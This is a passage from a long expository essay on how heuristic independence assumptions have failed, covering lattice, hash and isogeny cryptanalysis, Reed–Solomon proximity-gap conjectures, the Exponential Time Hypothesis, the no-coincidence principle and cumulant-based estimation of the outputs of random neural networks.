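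They announced this on NIST's mailing list in April 2025, in *Selected Algorithm 2022 OFFICIAL COMMENT*, and Ducas replied within hours. He pointed out that the estimate understates one part of the calculation by 2.5 bits and omits overheads of about 5 bits for Kyber-512, the smallest version. Together these exceed the 3.5 bits by which Kyber-512 was said to fall short. He also doubted that the assumed arithmetic was precise enough to pick out one solution among so many candidates. He agreed that dual attacks should be taken seriously and considered them roughly on par with primal attacks, but thought they still had to improve by a few bits to cross NIST's thresholds convincingly.

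The dispute is about a few bits. Even if Kyber-512 falls 3.5 bits short of the requirement, breaking it would take about 2^139 operations, which is far out of reach. But a standard is supposed to have a known margin, and for several years the published margin depended on an independence assumption that hardly anyone had examined.

### SHA-1 and generic attacks

Cryptographers who presume that a system has no exploitable structure left usually estimate its security by the work a generic attack would need, that is, an attack that treats the system as a random object of the same size. A generic attack also works on the real system, so structure can only reduce the work needed to break it. Errors in this presumption therefore make systems look safer than they are.

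SHA-1, which NIST published as a standard in 1995, turns a message of almost any length into 160 bits. A collision is a pair of different messages with the same output. 2^80 messages form about 2^159 pairs, and for a random function each pair collides with probability 2^−160. Finding a collision should therefore take about 2^80 evaluations.

SHA-1 expands each message block from 16 words to 80, using only XOR and rotation. An attacker can therefore calculate exactly how a difference between two messages spreads through the expansion, and look for a differential characteristic that ends with no difference. Because a hash function has no secret key, the attacker can also choose messages that meet the conditions of the early steps, leaving only the later steps to chance. Multiplying the probabilities of all 80 steps would make the attack seem much less likely to succeed than it is.

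In 2005 Xiaoyun Wang, Yiqun Lisa Yin and Hongbo Yu estimated that finding a SHA-1 collision would take about 2^69 evaluations. Marc Stevens and colleagues at CWI Amsterdam and Google produced the first one in 2017, two different PDF files with the same SHA-1 output, after about 2^63 evaluations, more than 100,000 times fewer than a generic attack needs. The attack's estimates also relied on probabilities for the later steps, but there could be no dispute like the one over Kyber, because anyone can hash the two files and compare the results.

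### SIDH and an older theorem

SHA-1's security weakened over more than a decade, while the security of SIDH, an encryption method that David Jao and Luca De Feo proposed in 2011, collapsed within days.

SIDH uses isogenies, which are maps between elliptic curves that preserve the rule for combining points. Each user picks a secret isogeny and publishes the curve it leads to. Finding an isogeny between two given curves appears to be hard, because no known method finds structure it can exploit in the network of curves that isogenies connect. The generic attack searches from both curves until the searches meet. For the smallest proposed version, which uses a 434-bit prime, this takes about 2^108 steps.

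Besides the two curves, each SIDH user had to publish where the secret isogeny sends certain known points, so that both users could arrive at a shared key. The designers presumed that this extra information would not help an attacker much. In 2017, Christophe Petit showed that it did help for some unusual parameters, but the proposed versions of SIDH seemed unaffected.

In July 2022 NIST kept SIKE, an encryption scheme built on SIDH, as one of four candidates for further evaluation. Later that month Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru published an attack that recovered keys for the smallest version in about an hour on a single processor core, and for the largest in less than 21 hours. They later reduced the time for the smallest version to about ten minutes.

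Their attack uses a theorem that Ernst Kani published in 1997 for reasons unrelated to cryptography. The theorem describes when a certain surface, built from two elliptic curves, splits into two elliptic curves again. Such a split almost never happens by chance. With the extra points, an attacker can make it happen when a guess about part of the secret is right, and so check the secret one piece at a time.

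The theorem was 14 years old when Jao and De Feo proposed SIDH, and another 11 years passed before anyone applied it to the scheme. Calculating how much computation the generic attack needs could not have revealed the weakness, because that attack ignores the extra points. There was no repair for SIDH itself, but the attack based on the theorem does not apply to isogeny schemes that do not publish such points.

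### Reed–Solomon codes near capacity

Many of the blockchain proof systems that use the Fiat–Shamir transform also rely on conjectures about Reed–Solomon codes. A codeword in such a code is the list of values that a polynomial of degree less than k, over a finite field with q elements, takes at n fixed points. The ratio ρ = k/n is called the rate.

The prover commits to several lists of values, and the verifier wants to know that each is close to a codeword. To save work, the verifier checks only a few positions of a randomly weighted sum of the lists. This is safe if the sum can often be close to a codeword only when the original lists are close to codewords too, and match them in the same positions. Researchers have proved this when "close" means differing in less than a proportion 1 − √ρ of the positions. Many systems instead relied on the assumption that it holds almost up to 1 − ρ, a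 limit known as capacity.

The assumption makes proofs shorter because the verifier can check fewer positions. At rate 1/4, the proved result guarantees that each check catches a cheat about half the time, so 128 checks are needed to reduce the chance of an undetected cheat to 2^−128. If the guarantee extended to capacity, each check would catch a cheat about three quarters of the time, and 64 checks would be enough.

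Two papers refuted the conjectures in late 2025, *On Reed–Solomon Proximity Gaps Conjectures* by Elizabeth Crites and Alistair Stewart, and *On the Distribution of the Distances of Random Words* by Benjamin Diamond and Angus Gruen. The problem becomes visible when one counts how many codewords differ from a random list in at most a proportion δ of the positions. On average there are about

2^(n · [H(δ) − (1 − ρ − δ) · log₂ q]),

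where H(δ) = −δ log₂ δ − (1 − δ) log₂(1 − δ). When δ is very close to 1 − ρ, the second term in the brackets is smaller than the first, and the count grows exponentially with n. The conjectures allowed only polynomial growth. In this range even random lists are close to codewords, so a random sum of random lists will usually pass the test, although the lists themselves are not close to codewords in the same positions.

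The count is an average that depends only on the code's size, so it is the same for a random code of that size. Even random codes do not behave as well as the conjectures require, although the conjectures are usually described as saying that Reed–Solomon codes behave like random codes up to capacity. A careful use of the random model would therefore have exposed the error. Crites and Stewart proposed corrected conjectures that apply only up to the point where the exponent reaches zero.

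The correction adds few checks if the new conjectures are true. At rate 1/4 with q = 2^128, the exponent reaches zero when δ is about 0.006 below capacity, and the number of checks rises from 64 to about 66. The count also shows only that nearby codewords exist, not how a cheat could find them efficiently. But the new conjectures still assume that Reed–Solomon codes have no special structure that matters below the corrected limit, and the count for random lists doesn't cover the lists that a cheat might choose.

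### Structured lattices

Kyber's designers made a similar assumption about its module lattices, which repeat an algebraic pattern that makes keys smaller and calculations faster. The official security analysis, quoted on the cr.yp.to blog (2026), treats the problem as if the lattice had no such pattern, because the best known attacks do not use it.

In February, *On the Concrete Hardness Gap Between MLWE and LWE* (Ogilvie, 2026) showed that the pattern in a structured lattice gives an attacker some advantage. Its symmetries turn one instance of the problem into many related ones, and the attacker can reuse the same computationally heavy preparation for all of them. The advantage over an unstructured lattice is 2 to 3 bits for ML-KEM and as much as 15 bits for some schemes that compute on encrypted data.

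In November 2026 Anthropic shared a quantum algorithm that exploits the structure much more deeply. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement by a group of cryptographers, describes its running time as n^O(log n) for module lattices with a fixed number of blocks, where n is the size of each block. This grows far more slowly than an exponential function. For example, doubling n from 1,024 to 2,048 multiplies n^(log₂ n) by about two million and 2^n by 2^1,024.

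The algorithm is useless against the current standards. According to CIRG, using it to attack even their smallest versions would take far more than 2^1,000 quantum operations. The speedup appears as n grows, but ML-KEM keeps n at 256 and gains security by adding blocks. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, advises current users of the standards to do nothing for now.

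The presumption has therefore failed for very large lattices, and it was off by a few bits for the lattices in use. CIRG expects improvements to the new attack soon, but does not know whether they will reduce the computation needed to break the standards. It recommends continuing the move to post-quantum encryption, because quantum computers could break the existing systems with far fewer resources. Anthropic found no improved quantum attack on unstructured lattices and no improved classical attack on mainstream systems of either kind. CIRG counts this as meaningful evidence for the security of unstructured lattices.

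### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

For SHA-1 and SIDH, cryptographers could at least calculate how much work a generic attack would take. Many other problems are believed to be hard without any such calculation, because everyone who has looked for a fast method has failed to find one.

3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some choice of true or false for n variables satisfies a list of conditions, each involving at most three variables. Trying every choice takes about 2^n steps. Researchers reduced this to about 1.618^n in 1985, 1.334^n in 1999 and 1.308^n in 2011. The improvements became smaller, and all the running times are still exponential. In 1999, Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which states that for some number c greater than 1, no algorithm solves 3-SAT in c^n steps. Researchers then used it to argue that many other problems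 have no fast algorithms.

On 26 October 2026 OpenAI released a refutation of the hypothesis, found by its AI, with a computer-checked proof. For every c greater than 1, the new algorithm takes fewer than c^n steps once n is large enough. Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) reports that other researchers posted simpler proofs within days. Anthropic published its own algorithm, and an internal model had found the central idea ten days before OpenAI's release. The hypothesis no longer supports the results that assumed it, but the problems they concern may still be hard. Whether P equals NP remains open, because a running time can be smaller than every exponential and still larger than every polynomial.

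CIRG mentions that recent cryptographic attacks on structured lattices build on the refutation. These attacks run on ordinary computers in slightly less than exponential time, and are separate from Anthropic's quantum algorithm.

The evidence that 3-SAT takes exponential time was that successive algorithms had stopped improving much. This suggested a limit, but it could equally have meant that researchers were all refining similar ideas. No random model predicted exponential time, so there was no independence assumption to check for missing correlations.

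### The weaknesses announced in December 2026

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI published a joint statement about weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Researchers at the two companies had found them separately while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. They do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards and are unrelated to Anthropic's lattice results. The companies say the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public.

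The statement does not name the affected systems, and the companies are withholding their methods. They reported the weaknesses to the US government, support its call for a faster move to the post-quantum standards, and plan to move their own systems in the first half of 2027. Without more detail, outsiders cannot tell which presumption failed or how much less computation the attacks now need.

The companies defend this kind of testing on the grounds that trust in a cryptographic system comes from its surviving repeated attempts to break it. The same kind of evidence supported the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The strength of such evidence depends on how capable the people and programs making the attempts have been.

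## Whether every failure has a discoverable reason

Nearly all the failed estimates described so far have a known cause. A rule for combining solutions explains why a³ + b³ = c³ has no solutions in positive integers, and a theorem about surfaces explains why SIDH was weak. In *What Makes Mathematicians Believe Unproved Mathematical Statements?*, Gowers (2023) generalized this kind of experience into the no-coincidence principle, which holds that if "an apparently outrageous coincidence happens in mathematics", there is a reason for it.

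One of his examples is the number e^(π√163), which is about 262,537,412,640,768,743.99999999999925. Nothing obvious connects e, π and √163 with whole numbers, so the heuristic probability of coming this close to one is about 1 in a trillion. The number is this close because it is the sum of a series that starts with the whole numbers 640,320³ and 744, and all the later terms are tiny. The series is related to the fact that 163 is the largest squarefree k for which the field ℚ(√−k) has class number 1.

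Gowers uses the principle to explain what mathematicians mean when they call an unproved statement probable. Most believe that π is normal, meaning every string of digits appears as often as it would in a random sequence. Nobody had found a bias in the first 62.8 trillion digits, and it is hard to imagine an argument for a bias that starts only after that. In his view, their confidence is a judgement that no such argument exists.

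### What counts as a coincidence

The six digits of π that start at the 20th decimal place are 626433. They had a one in a million chance of appearing there, as did any other six digits. Gowers would have been surprised by 000000, because it is easy to describe. There is a run of six 9s among the first 800 digits. The chance of a run of six equal digits that early in a random sequence is slightly less than 1%. Gowers considers the run surprising, but not surprising enough to need a reason.

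Hilton, of the Alignment Research Center, limits the principle to statements that can be specified in n bits and have a heuristic probability far below 2^−n. For example, about 1,000 statements can be specified in 10 bits. If each has a 1% chance of being true, about ten will be true by luck, and there need not be a reason for any of them.

This excludes some apparent counterexamples. Some numbers have binary digits that no program can predict better than by guessing. A statement that correctly lists the first k digits of such a number is true for no reason, and its heuristic probability is 2^−k. But the statement takes about k bits to write down, so it is not a coincidence in Hilton's sense.

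### Existence, length and checking

The principle is easy to confuse with stronger claims. Three claims need separate evidence:

- Every true statement that looks extremely improbable has a reason.
- The reason is short compared with the list of all the cases that the statement covers.
- A program can check the reason efficiently.

For a finite object, the claim that a reason exists is trivial unless the reason has to be short. If a circuit outputs 1 on all of its 2^100 inputs, a list of all the results proves it. Christiano and colleagues count this list as an explanation, but a bad one, because each line is another unexplained coincidence. They suggest scoring an explanation roughly by the logarithm of the probability it assigns to the statement, minus the explanation's length.

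None of the three claims implies that anyone will find the reason. For example, a programmer can use cryptography to disguise how a program works. The programmer knows a short reason for its behaviour, but everyone else may have no practical way to discover it.

### The evidence that reasons exist

The earlier figure, that heuristic arguments support more than three quarters of open problems in number theory, comes from a random sample that Christiano and colleagues took from a list of 105 Wikipedia pages. About 30% of the conjectures followed from the Cramér model and about 6% from the kind of estimate used for Fermat's equation. They thought a specialist could probably find heuristic support for more than 90%.

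They warn against taking these figures too seriously, because they had no formal definition of a valid heuristic argument to guard against their own bias and could not measure how often someone could argue just as convincingly for a false conclusion. The survey is also only indirect evidence for the principle, because it counts conjectures that heuristics support, while the principle is about true statements that heuristics make look almost impossible.

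Their other evidence is more relevant. They believe that mathematicians have found adequate heuristic explanations for a large majority of well-studied numerical regularities, and that thoroughly investigating an unexplained one would very probably produce an explanation within months or years. They doubt that this impression comes from forgetting the failures, because a regularity that nobody could explain would be famous.

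This is still an impression rather than a count. Chebyshev's bias, one of their examples, went unexplained for many decades. They also point out that mathematicians avoid subjects where little can be proved, such as the many simple processes that resemble the Collatz problem (halve a number if it is even, otherwise triple it and add 1, and repeat). Experience from number theory may therefore be weak evidence about objects that nobody chose for their structure.

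### A conjecture about circuits

Eric Neyman proposed a precise version of the principle in the Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025). It is about reversible circuits, in which every gate gives different outputs for different inputs, so the whole circuit does too. The circuit takes 3n bits and outputs 3n bits. Call it zero-avoiding if no input that ends in n zeros gives an output that ends in n zeros. A heuristic estimate makes this look almost impossible:

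1. There are 2^(2n) inputs that end in n zeros, because the other 2n bits can be anything.
2. If the circuit behaves like a random permutation, each of these inputs gives an output ending in n zeros with probability 2^−n.
3. If the outputs are independent, the probability that none of them ends in n zeros is (1 − 2^−n)^(2^(2n)), or about e^(−2^n).

For n = 20, this probability is about 10^−455,000. Neyman suggests building random circuits from n² layers of n gates, each acting on three bits. There are at most about 10^70,000 such circuits for n = 20, so we should not expect even one of them to be zero-avoiding by chance. But some are, such as a circuit that only flips every bit, which turns the final zeros into ones.

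Neyman conjectures that there is a checking program that runs in polynomial time. It receives a circuit and a string of advice, and has two properties:

- For every zero-avoiding circuit, some advice of polynomial length makes the program accept.
- For 99% of random circuits, no advice makes it accept.

The advice serves as the reason, but it does not have to be a proof. Suppose a circuit leaves the first n bits unchanged and scrambles the other 2n with no visible pattern. Only 2^n combinations of the scrambled bits matter, so the probability that the circuit is zero-avoiding rises to (1 − 2^−n)^(2^n), or about 37%. The program has to accept the advice "the first n bits never change" because some of these circuits are zero-avoiding, even though most are not.

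Allowing such mistakes makes the conjecture much weaker than NP = coNP, which Neyman and his colleagues think is false. For any logical formula with n variables, we can build a circuit that leaves its last n bits unchanged if the first n bits satisfy the formula and flips them otherwise. This circuit is zero-avoiding exactly when the formula has no solution. A program that was never wrong about any circuit would therefore provide short proofs that formulas have no solution, and NP would equal coNP. Neyman's program only has to reject nearly all random circuits, and very few of those resemble the circuit above.

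The Center had first tried a simpler property, that a circuit with one output bit always outputs 1. This did not work, because a program could check it without advice by trying a few random inputs. The property was also unsurprising, because many natural kinds of random circuit give the same output on every input.

### What supports the conjecture

Neyman reports that in experiments with small zero-avoiding circuits, the structure responsible was obvious at a glance, but these experiments cannot show whether this remains true for large circuits. The discussion of *A computational no-coincidence principle* also describes a similar statement about triangles in random graphs, which the Center proved. The graph has three groups of n points, and each possible link between groups is present with probability about 1/√n. With 10,000 points in each group, the expected number of triangles is about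 a million, give or take a few thousand. If a large graph has far more triangles than expected, there is always a short piece of advice that lets a program detect the excess in less time than it would take to count them. Dmitry Vaintrob and Aryan Bhatt extended the result to other polygons. The Center concluded that these cases were too simple to be a real test.

Many theoretical computer scientists think the conjecture about circuits is false, according to the same discussion. Refuting it by example would be difficult, because a proof that a family of circuits is zero-avoiding could itself serve as the missing advice. Neyman notes that an indirect refutation is still possible. It would show that every checking program misses some circuit, without identifying the circuit. If the conjecture is true, he expects that it cannot be proved from the standard axioms of mathematics, because no proof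 could rule out that some circuit is zero-avoiding purely by chance.

Dunbar and Aaronson (2025), in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, propose a version of the conjecture for neural networks with random weights. Their rare property is that no input in a given set makes all the network's outputs negative. They argue that if the conjecture is true, its truth is evidence that rare behaviour leaves detectable structure in a network. If it is false, circuits that nobody can interpret may be common, and we should expect to find them inside AI models. Neyman similarly writes that a refutation might cause the Center to lose faith that neural networks can be explained in its sense.

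### True statements that no one can prove

Christiano and colleagues' best candidate for a counterexample is the consistency of ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. ZFC is consistent if no proof from its axioms ends in a contradiction. There are infinitely many proofs, so if each had some independent chance of reaching a contradiction, one of them almost surely would. Mathematicians nevertheless believe that ZFC is consistent, and Kurt Gödel showed that if it is, it cannot prove its own consistency.

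Christiano and colleagues suggest two possible reasons for the consistency of set theory. The first is that its axioms describe steps for building large sets from smaller ones. If the process eventually produces a set closed under all the steps, the axioms are true of that set and cannot contradict one another. Such a set exists if there is an inaccessible cardinal, which is too large to reach from below by these steps. But they have no idea whether a good heuristic argument would support its existence.

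The second possible reason is that ZFC can prove the consistency of any finite list of its axioms, and can also prove that such a proof exists for every list. A contradiction would use only finitely many axioms, so an estimator that treated the existence of an argument as evidence could conclude that ZFC is consistent. A theorem by Martin Löb prevents ordinary proof systems from inferring, in general, that a statement is true because a proof of it exists, but the theorem does not seem to apply to heuristic estimators. Christiano and colleagues think it is too early to say whether either reason would count.

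They also suspect that unprovable truths are common in ordinary mathematics, a view they share with John Conway, who wrote about "unsettleable" problems in arithmetic in 2013. Suppose a complicated function f gives 0 or 1 for every whole number and has no apparent pattern. Consider the claim that, for every N above 100, more than 1% of the first N values are 1s. If the values were coin flips, the claim would fail with probability about 4 × 10^−29. But a proof would need to use some pattern in f, and there may be none.

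The heuristic predicts this claim, so it is not a counterexample to the principle. Conway called such statements "probvious". A counterexample would have to be true even though every available heuristic argument counted against it.

### Whether some facts are true for no reason

One participant in the discussion of Neyman's conjecture argued that replacing proofs with heuristic arguments only postpones the problem, because any formal system for such arguments will also have blind spots. They preferred Stephen Wolfram's view that many computations have no shortcut, so the only explanation of the result is that the computation came out that way. For example, someone might run an arbitrary 15,000-bit program for 15,000 steps and find that it has not stopped. It might never stop, and there might be no further reason.

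Hilton's condition partly answers this. There are 2^15,000 programs of that length, so it is not surprising that some run forever. But the condition protects the principle by excluding most facts about arbitrary programs. The blind spots are a more serious worry. Christiano and colleagues show that no estimator can become certain of every true statement, but they know of no similar argument against an estimator that merely never rules out a true one.

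The principle might also hold only for systems that a short summary can describe, such as the graphs with too many triangles. Circuits can do any computation, so their behaviour may depend on details that no summary captures.

It is also unclear whether a single formal language could express every reason. Some reasons are statistical. A circuit whose last layer consists mostly of OR gates will tend to output more 1s than 0s, because an OR gate with random inputs outputs 1 three quarters of the time. Other reasons are purely logical. A circuit that searches for counterexamples to a true theorem always outputs 0, because there are none to find. One circuit can include parts of both kinds, so a complete account of circuits would have to combine statistics and logic, even if they are separate subjects. The limits that Gödel and cryptography impose would still apply to that account.

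A more basic objection is that surprise alone is no evidence of a reason, because improbable things happen constantly. An improbable result is evidence of hidden structure only if some reasonably likely structure would have made it more probable. Gowers accepts part of this, since he thinks that whether something counts as a miracle depends on what the observer already knows. He offers no justification for the principle beyond experience, and finds its success mysterious.

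### What a failed estimate is evidence of

Suppose that twin primes stopped appearing beyond some point. Christiano and colleagues say we should eventually stop expecting more of them, whatever the heuristic argument predicts. If the principle holds, the argument must also have missed something that someone could state, so it would be worth looking for.

They applied this advice to one of their own estimates, of the total weight of all round trips that visit every point in a network once. A trip's weight is the product of the weights of its links. They imagined picking as many links as there are points, at random, with heavier links more likely to be picked. A round trip needs exactly one link out of every point and exactly one into every point, and they treated these two conditions as independent.

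The estimate worked well for many networks. But when a few links were much heavier than the rest, it was worse than a crude estimate based on the average weight, because the same heavy link often came up twice and made both conditions fail together. A corrected estimate, which assumed independence only among draws with no repeated link, was usually much better than the earlier ones.

A failure can be evidence of structure even for someone who doubts the principle. Suppose a model gives the observed result a probability of one in a million, and there was a 1 in 1,000 chance of some overlooked structure that would give the result a 50% chance. The structure is now about 500 times more likely than luck. A less extreme failure is much weaker evidence. For example, the search for solutions to a³ + b³ = c³ had a 5% chance of finding none under the model. With the same 1 in 1,000 starting chance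 of a structure, and a structure that guaranteed no solutions, luck would still be about 50 times more likely.

The calculation for the one-in-a-million result assumes that the only possible explanations are luck and a structure that someone could describe. Without the principle, the events might instead depend on one another in a way that has no short description. The failure would then show that the estimate was wrong, but not how to correct it or which other estimates to distrust. The only remedy would be to measure the quantity directly.

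Finding the correct reason for a pattern may not show that the pattern continues. Gowers gives the example of placing n points on a circle and joining every pair with a straight line. For one to five points, the lines divide the circle into 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 regions, if no three lines cross at the same point inside the circle. The doubling looks too regular to be an accident, and it does have a reason. The number of regions is the sum of the first five binomial coefficients for n − 1, which is a power of 2 as long as n is at most 5, but is 31 when n is 6.

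## Neural networks with random weights

The Alignment Research Center's work on neural networks starts with networks whose weights are random. These networks are untrained, so they have no learned structure for an estimate to miss. Even so, some natural independence assumptions about them are wrong.

### Why wide random networks are nearly Gaussian

A multilayer perceptron (MLP) is one of the simplest kinds of neural network. It turns a list of n numbers into another list through a series of layers. Each layer computes n weighted sums of the numbers from the layer before, called preactivations, then applies a fixed activation function to each sum to get the layer's activations. A common choice is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with 0 and leaves the rest unchanged. The n² weights of a layer form a matrix W, so a layer with input x has preactivations Wx. The number n is the network's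 width, and the number of layers is its depth.

In a random network, each weight is drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0. For ReLU networks, the usual variance is 2/n, where n is the number of inputs to each neuron. ReLU removes about half of the sum of squares, and the factor of 2 compensates, so the activations stay roughly the same size from layer to layer.

One can study how a network's preactivations vary over random weights for a fixed input, or over random inputs for fixed weights. Most of the theory of wide networks is about random weights. But a network with a particular draw of the weights is a deterministic object, and its average output over all inputs is a definite number.

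For a fixed input, a preactivation is a sum of the previous layer's activations, each multiplied by a normally distributed weight. If we also hold those activations fixed, the preactivation is exactly normal, and its variance is 2/n times the sum of their squares. That sum depends on the earlier weights, so the variance differs from one random network to the next. In the second layer, it typically differs from its average by about 14% at width 256 and by 2% at width 10,000. Across random networks, the preactivation therefore follows a mixture of normal distributions with different variances, which is not quite normal.

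All the neurons in a layer share this variance, so they are not quite independent either. They are uncorrelated, but a large value at one neuron makes large values, positive or negative, slightly more likely at the others. These effects shrink like 1/n. In the limit of infinite width, the outputs for any set of inputs are jointly normal, so their means and covariances determine their joint distribution.

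The argument is less direct when the weights are fixed and the inputs are random. A preactivation is a weighted sum of many activations, so by the central limit theorem it should be close to normal as long as the activations are not too strongly related.

### Correlated outputs for different inputs

If a random network behaved like a random function, its outputs on two different inputs would be independent. Dunbar and Aaronson needed the outputs to be nearly independent for their version of the no-coincidence conjecture, and they worked out when this holds.

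They choose the scale of the inputs and weights so that every preactivation has variance 1. In a very wide network, the only thing left to follow is the correlation k between a neuron's preactivations on the two inputs. One layer later the correlation is

C(k) = E[σ(z₁)σ(z₂)] / E[σ(z)²],

where σ is the activation function, E means the average, and z₁ and z₂ are standard normal variables with correlation k. Dunbar and Aaronson write σ as a combination of Hermite polynomials (1, z, z² − 1, z³ − 3z and so on), which are uncorrelated with one another when z is standard normal. This turns C into a power series,

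C(k) = c₀ + c₁k + c₂k² + …,

whose coefficients are never negative and add up to 1. The first coefficient, c₀, is the square of the average of σ(z), divided by the average of σ(z)². If σ has a nonzero average, two inputs with no correlation therefore become positively correlated after a single layer.

For ReLU, c₀ is 1/π, or about 0.32. ReLU never outputs a negative number, so the activations for any two inputs share a positive average. The next layer multiplies this shared part by the same weights for both inputs, which makes the results similar.

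Dunbar and Aaronson prove that the correlation between inputs that are not multiples of each other falls to zero exponentially with depth if σ is nonlinear and has average zero. If the average is not zero, the correlation approaches a positive limit. For ReLU this limit is 1, so a very deep and wide ReLU network gives nearly the same output for all inputs of the same length. The repair is to subtract ReLU's average, 1/√(2π) or about 0.399, from its output. For two inputs that start with a correlation of 0.5, the formula gives:

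| Layers applied | Correlation with ReLU | Correlation with ReLU minus 0.399 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.43 |
| 5 | 0.81 | 0.18 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.05 |

The function tanh, an S-shaped curve that is symmetric about zero, needs no such repair. GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, does.

Zero correlation guarantees independence only if the outputs are jointly normal, and at finite width they are only approximately so. The remaining error is of order 1/n, and adding layers does not remove it. Dunbar and Aaronson note that making the dependence exponentially small may require an exponentially large width. In the random reversible circuits of Neyman's conjecture, the dependence is already exponentially small at polynomial size. The calculation for networks also assumes, without proof, that terms of order 1/n² stay small.

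### Reusing the weights in the backward pass

Training a network requires its gradient, which describes how the output would change if the weights changed slightly. The standard method for computing it, backpropagation, works backwards from the output and multiplies by the transpose of each weight matrix in turn. The gradient would be much easier to analyse if each of these matrices were random and independent of the one used in the forward pass. Samuel Schoenholz and colleagues made this gradient independence assumption in *Deep Information Propagation* (2017), where they studied how signals and gradients grow or shrink with depth.

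The assumption is false, because both passes use the same weights. Greg Yang's *Tensor Programs II* (2020) gave a condition under which it still gives the right answer in the limit of large width, and showed that it can give wrong answers when the condition fails.

A small calculation illustrates the problem. Let x be an input with 10,000 entries whose squares add up to 10,000, and let W be a 10,000 × 10,000 matrix of random weights with variance 1/10,000. Let h = Wx, and let the output be half the sum of the squares of the entries of h. The gradient of the output with respect to h is h, and the gradient with respect to x is WᵀWx, where Wᵀ is the transpose of W.

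If Wᵀ were unrelated to W, this gradient would point in a random direction. Its inner product with x would be 0, give or take about 100, and its squared length would be about 10,000. The true inner product is the squared length of Wx, which is about 10,000. The gradient therefore has a large component along x, which brings its squared length to about 20,000.

Yang's condition requires the final weights, which combine the last layer's activations into the output, to be random with mean zero, independent of all the other weights, and used nowhere else in the network. The example violates this because every square has the same output weight, 1/2. If each square is instead given a random sign, the inner product with x becomes a sum of 10,000 terms with random signs, so it is typically about 170 instead of 10,000. The average squared length is then 10,002, almost exactly what the independence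 assumption predicts.

Most standard networks satisfy the condition when training starts. Yang proved that, for these networks, the assumption gives the correct limit of the neural tangent kernel, which describes how a small training step on one input changes the output on another. Yang's *Tensor Programs III*, from later in 2020, gave a second justification by showing that the weights and activations of a wide random network become "free" of one another, which is the counterpart of independence for large random matrices. The assumption can therefore be used to calculate particular limits, although the two sets of weights are never independent.

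### Cumulants and the presumption of independence

The results so far describe typical random networks. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) instead use the weights of one particular network to estimate its average output over normally distributed inputs, without running the network on any of them. They call such an estimate mechanistic because it comes from analysing the weights and does not assume that untested inputs behave like tested ones.

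Their method is cumulant propagation, which Christiano, Neyman and Xu introduced in 2022. Cumulants are numbers that describe a distribution. The first-order cumulants are the means, and the second-order cumulants are the variances and covariances. For two variables,

E[XY] = E[X] · E[Y] + κ(X, Y),

where κ(X, Y) is their covariance. Setting it to zero gives the presumption of independence, as in the first estimate of the number of twin primes.

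A third-order cumulant κ(X, Y, Z) is the part of E[XYZ] that the means and covariances do not account for. Suppose X and Y are independent coin flips, each +1 or −1, and Z is their product. Any two of the variables are independent, and all the means and covariances are zero. But XYZ is always 1, so the third-order cumulant is 1. A calculation using only means and covariances would treat the variables as unrelated.

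All cumulants of a normal distribution above the second order are zero, so these higher cumulants measure how far a distribution is from normal. In a wide random network they tend to be small, and they get smaller as the order increases. Cumulant propagation tracks cumulants up to a chosen order K and drops nearly everything above it.

### One layer, step by step

With K = 2, the method follows only means and covariances. It processes each layer as follows:

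1. Start with the means and the covariance matrix of the numbers entering the layer. For the first layer, Wu and colleagues take independent inputs with mean 0 and variance 1.
2. Apply the weights. If the means are μ and the covariance matrix is Σ, the preactivations have means Wμ and covariance matrix WΣWᵀ. This step is exact.
3. Treat the preactivations as jointly normal, and calculate the mean of each activation. For ReLU and a preactivation with mean 0 and variance 1, it is 0.399.
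4. Calculate the variance of each activation in the same way. In this example it is 0.341.
5. For each pair of neurons, multiply the covariance of their preactivations by the average slope of the activation function at each neuron. ReLU has slope 1 for positive numbers and 0 for negative ones, so its average slope here is 1/2 and the covariance falls to a quarter.
6. Use the new means and covariances as the starting point for the next layer.

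After the last layer, the means are the estimate. Most of the presuming happens in step 3, because the preactivations are only approximately normal.

Step 5 is also an approximation, because it keeps only the first term of a series in powers of the covariance. The error is small for two different neurons. At width 256, a typical correlation between them is about 0.06. For that correlation, step 5 gives a covariance of 0.0156, and the exact value for normal variables is 0.0159.

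But the same shortcut would give 0.25 instead of 0.341 for a neuron's variance, because a neuron's correlation with itself is 1 and so the later terms of the series are not small. Each neuron in the next layer adds up n of these variances, so the errors would accumulate instead of cancelling. This is why step 4 handles variances separately. At higher orders, any cumulant in which the same neuron appears more than once needs similar care.

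Wu and colleagues tested a version without this correction or a related one for odd K, and its error stopped falling as the networks got wider. With both corrections, the mean squared error falls like 1/n^K.

Higher orders require much more computation. At width 256, the third-order cumulants of a layer form a table of 256³ (about 17 million) entries, many of them duplicates. Wu and colleagues found a more compact way to represent the highest-order table when K is 3 or more, which reduces the computation by a factor of about n without changing the estimate.

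### How much faster than sampling

Running a network of width n on one input takes about n² multiplications per layer. Sampling needs about 1/ε² inputs for a mean squared error of ε², so it takes time proportional to n²/ε². Wu and colleagues prove that their fastest version takes time proportional to n/ε², a factor of n faster. The theorem holds for any fixed depth, provided that ε² is at most of order 1/n². It covers polynomial activation functions, though Wu and colleagues expect it to extend to others such as ReLU.

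They also tested the method on ReLU networks of width 256, using about 17 billion samples per network to find the true averages. With two hidden layers, the compact versions had about 1/1,000 of the mean squared error of sampling for the same amount of computation. With four, they had between 1/10 and 1/100. Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* describes the best results with four hidden layers as matching sampling's error with less than 1/100 of the arithmetic. With eight hidden layers, the method was worse than sampling once K reached 4.

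These comparisons count arithmetic operations, but the method often took longer to run than sampling because Wu and colleagues had not optimized their code.

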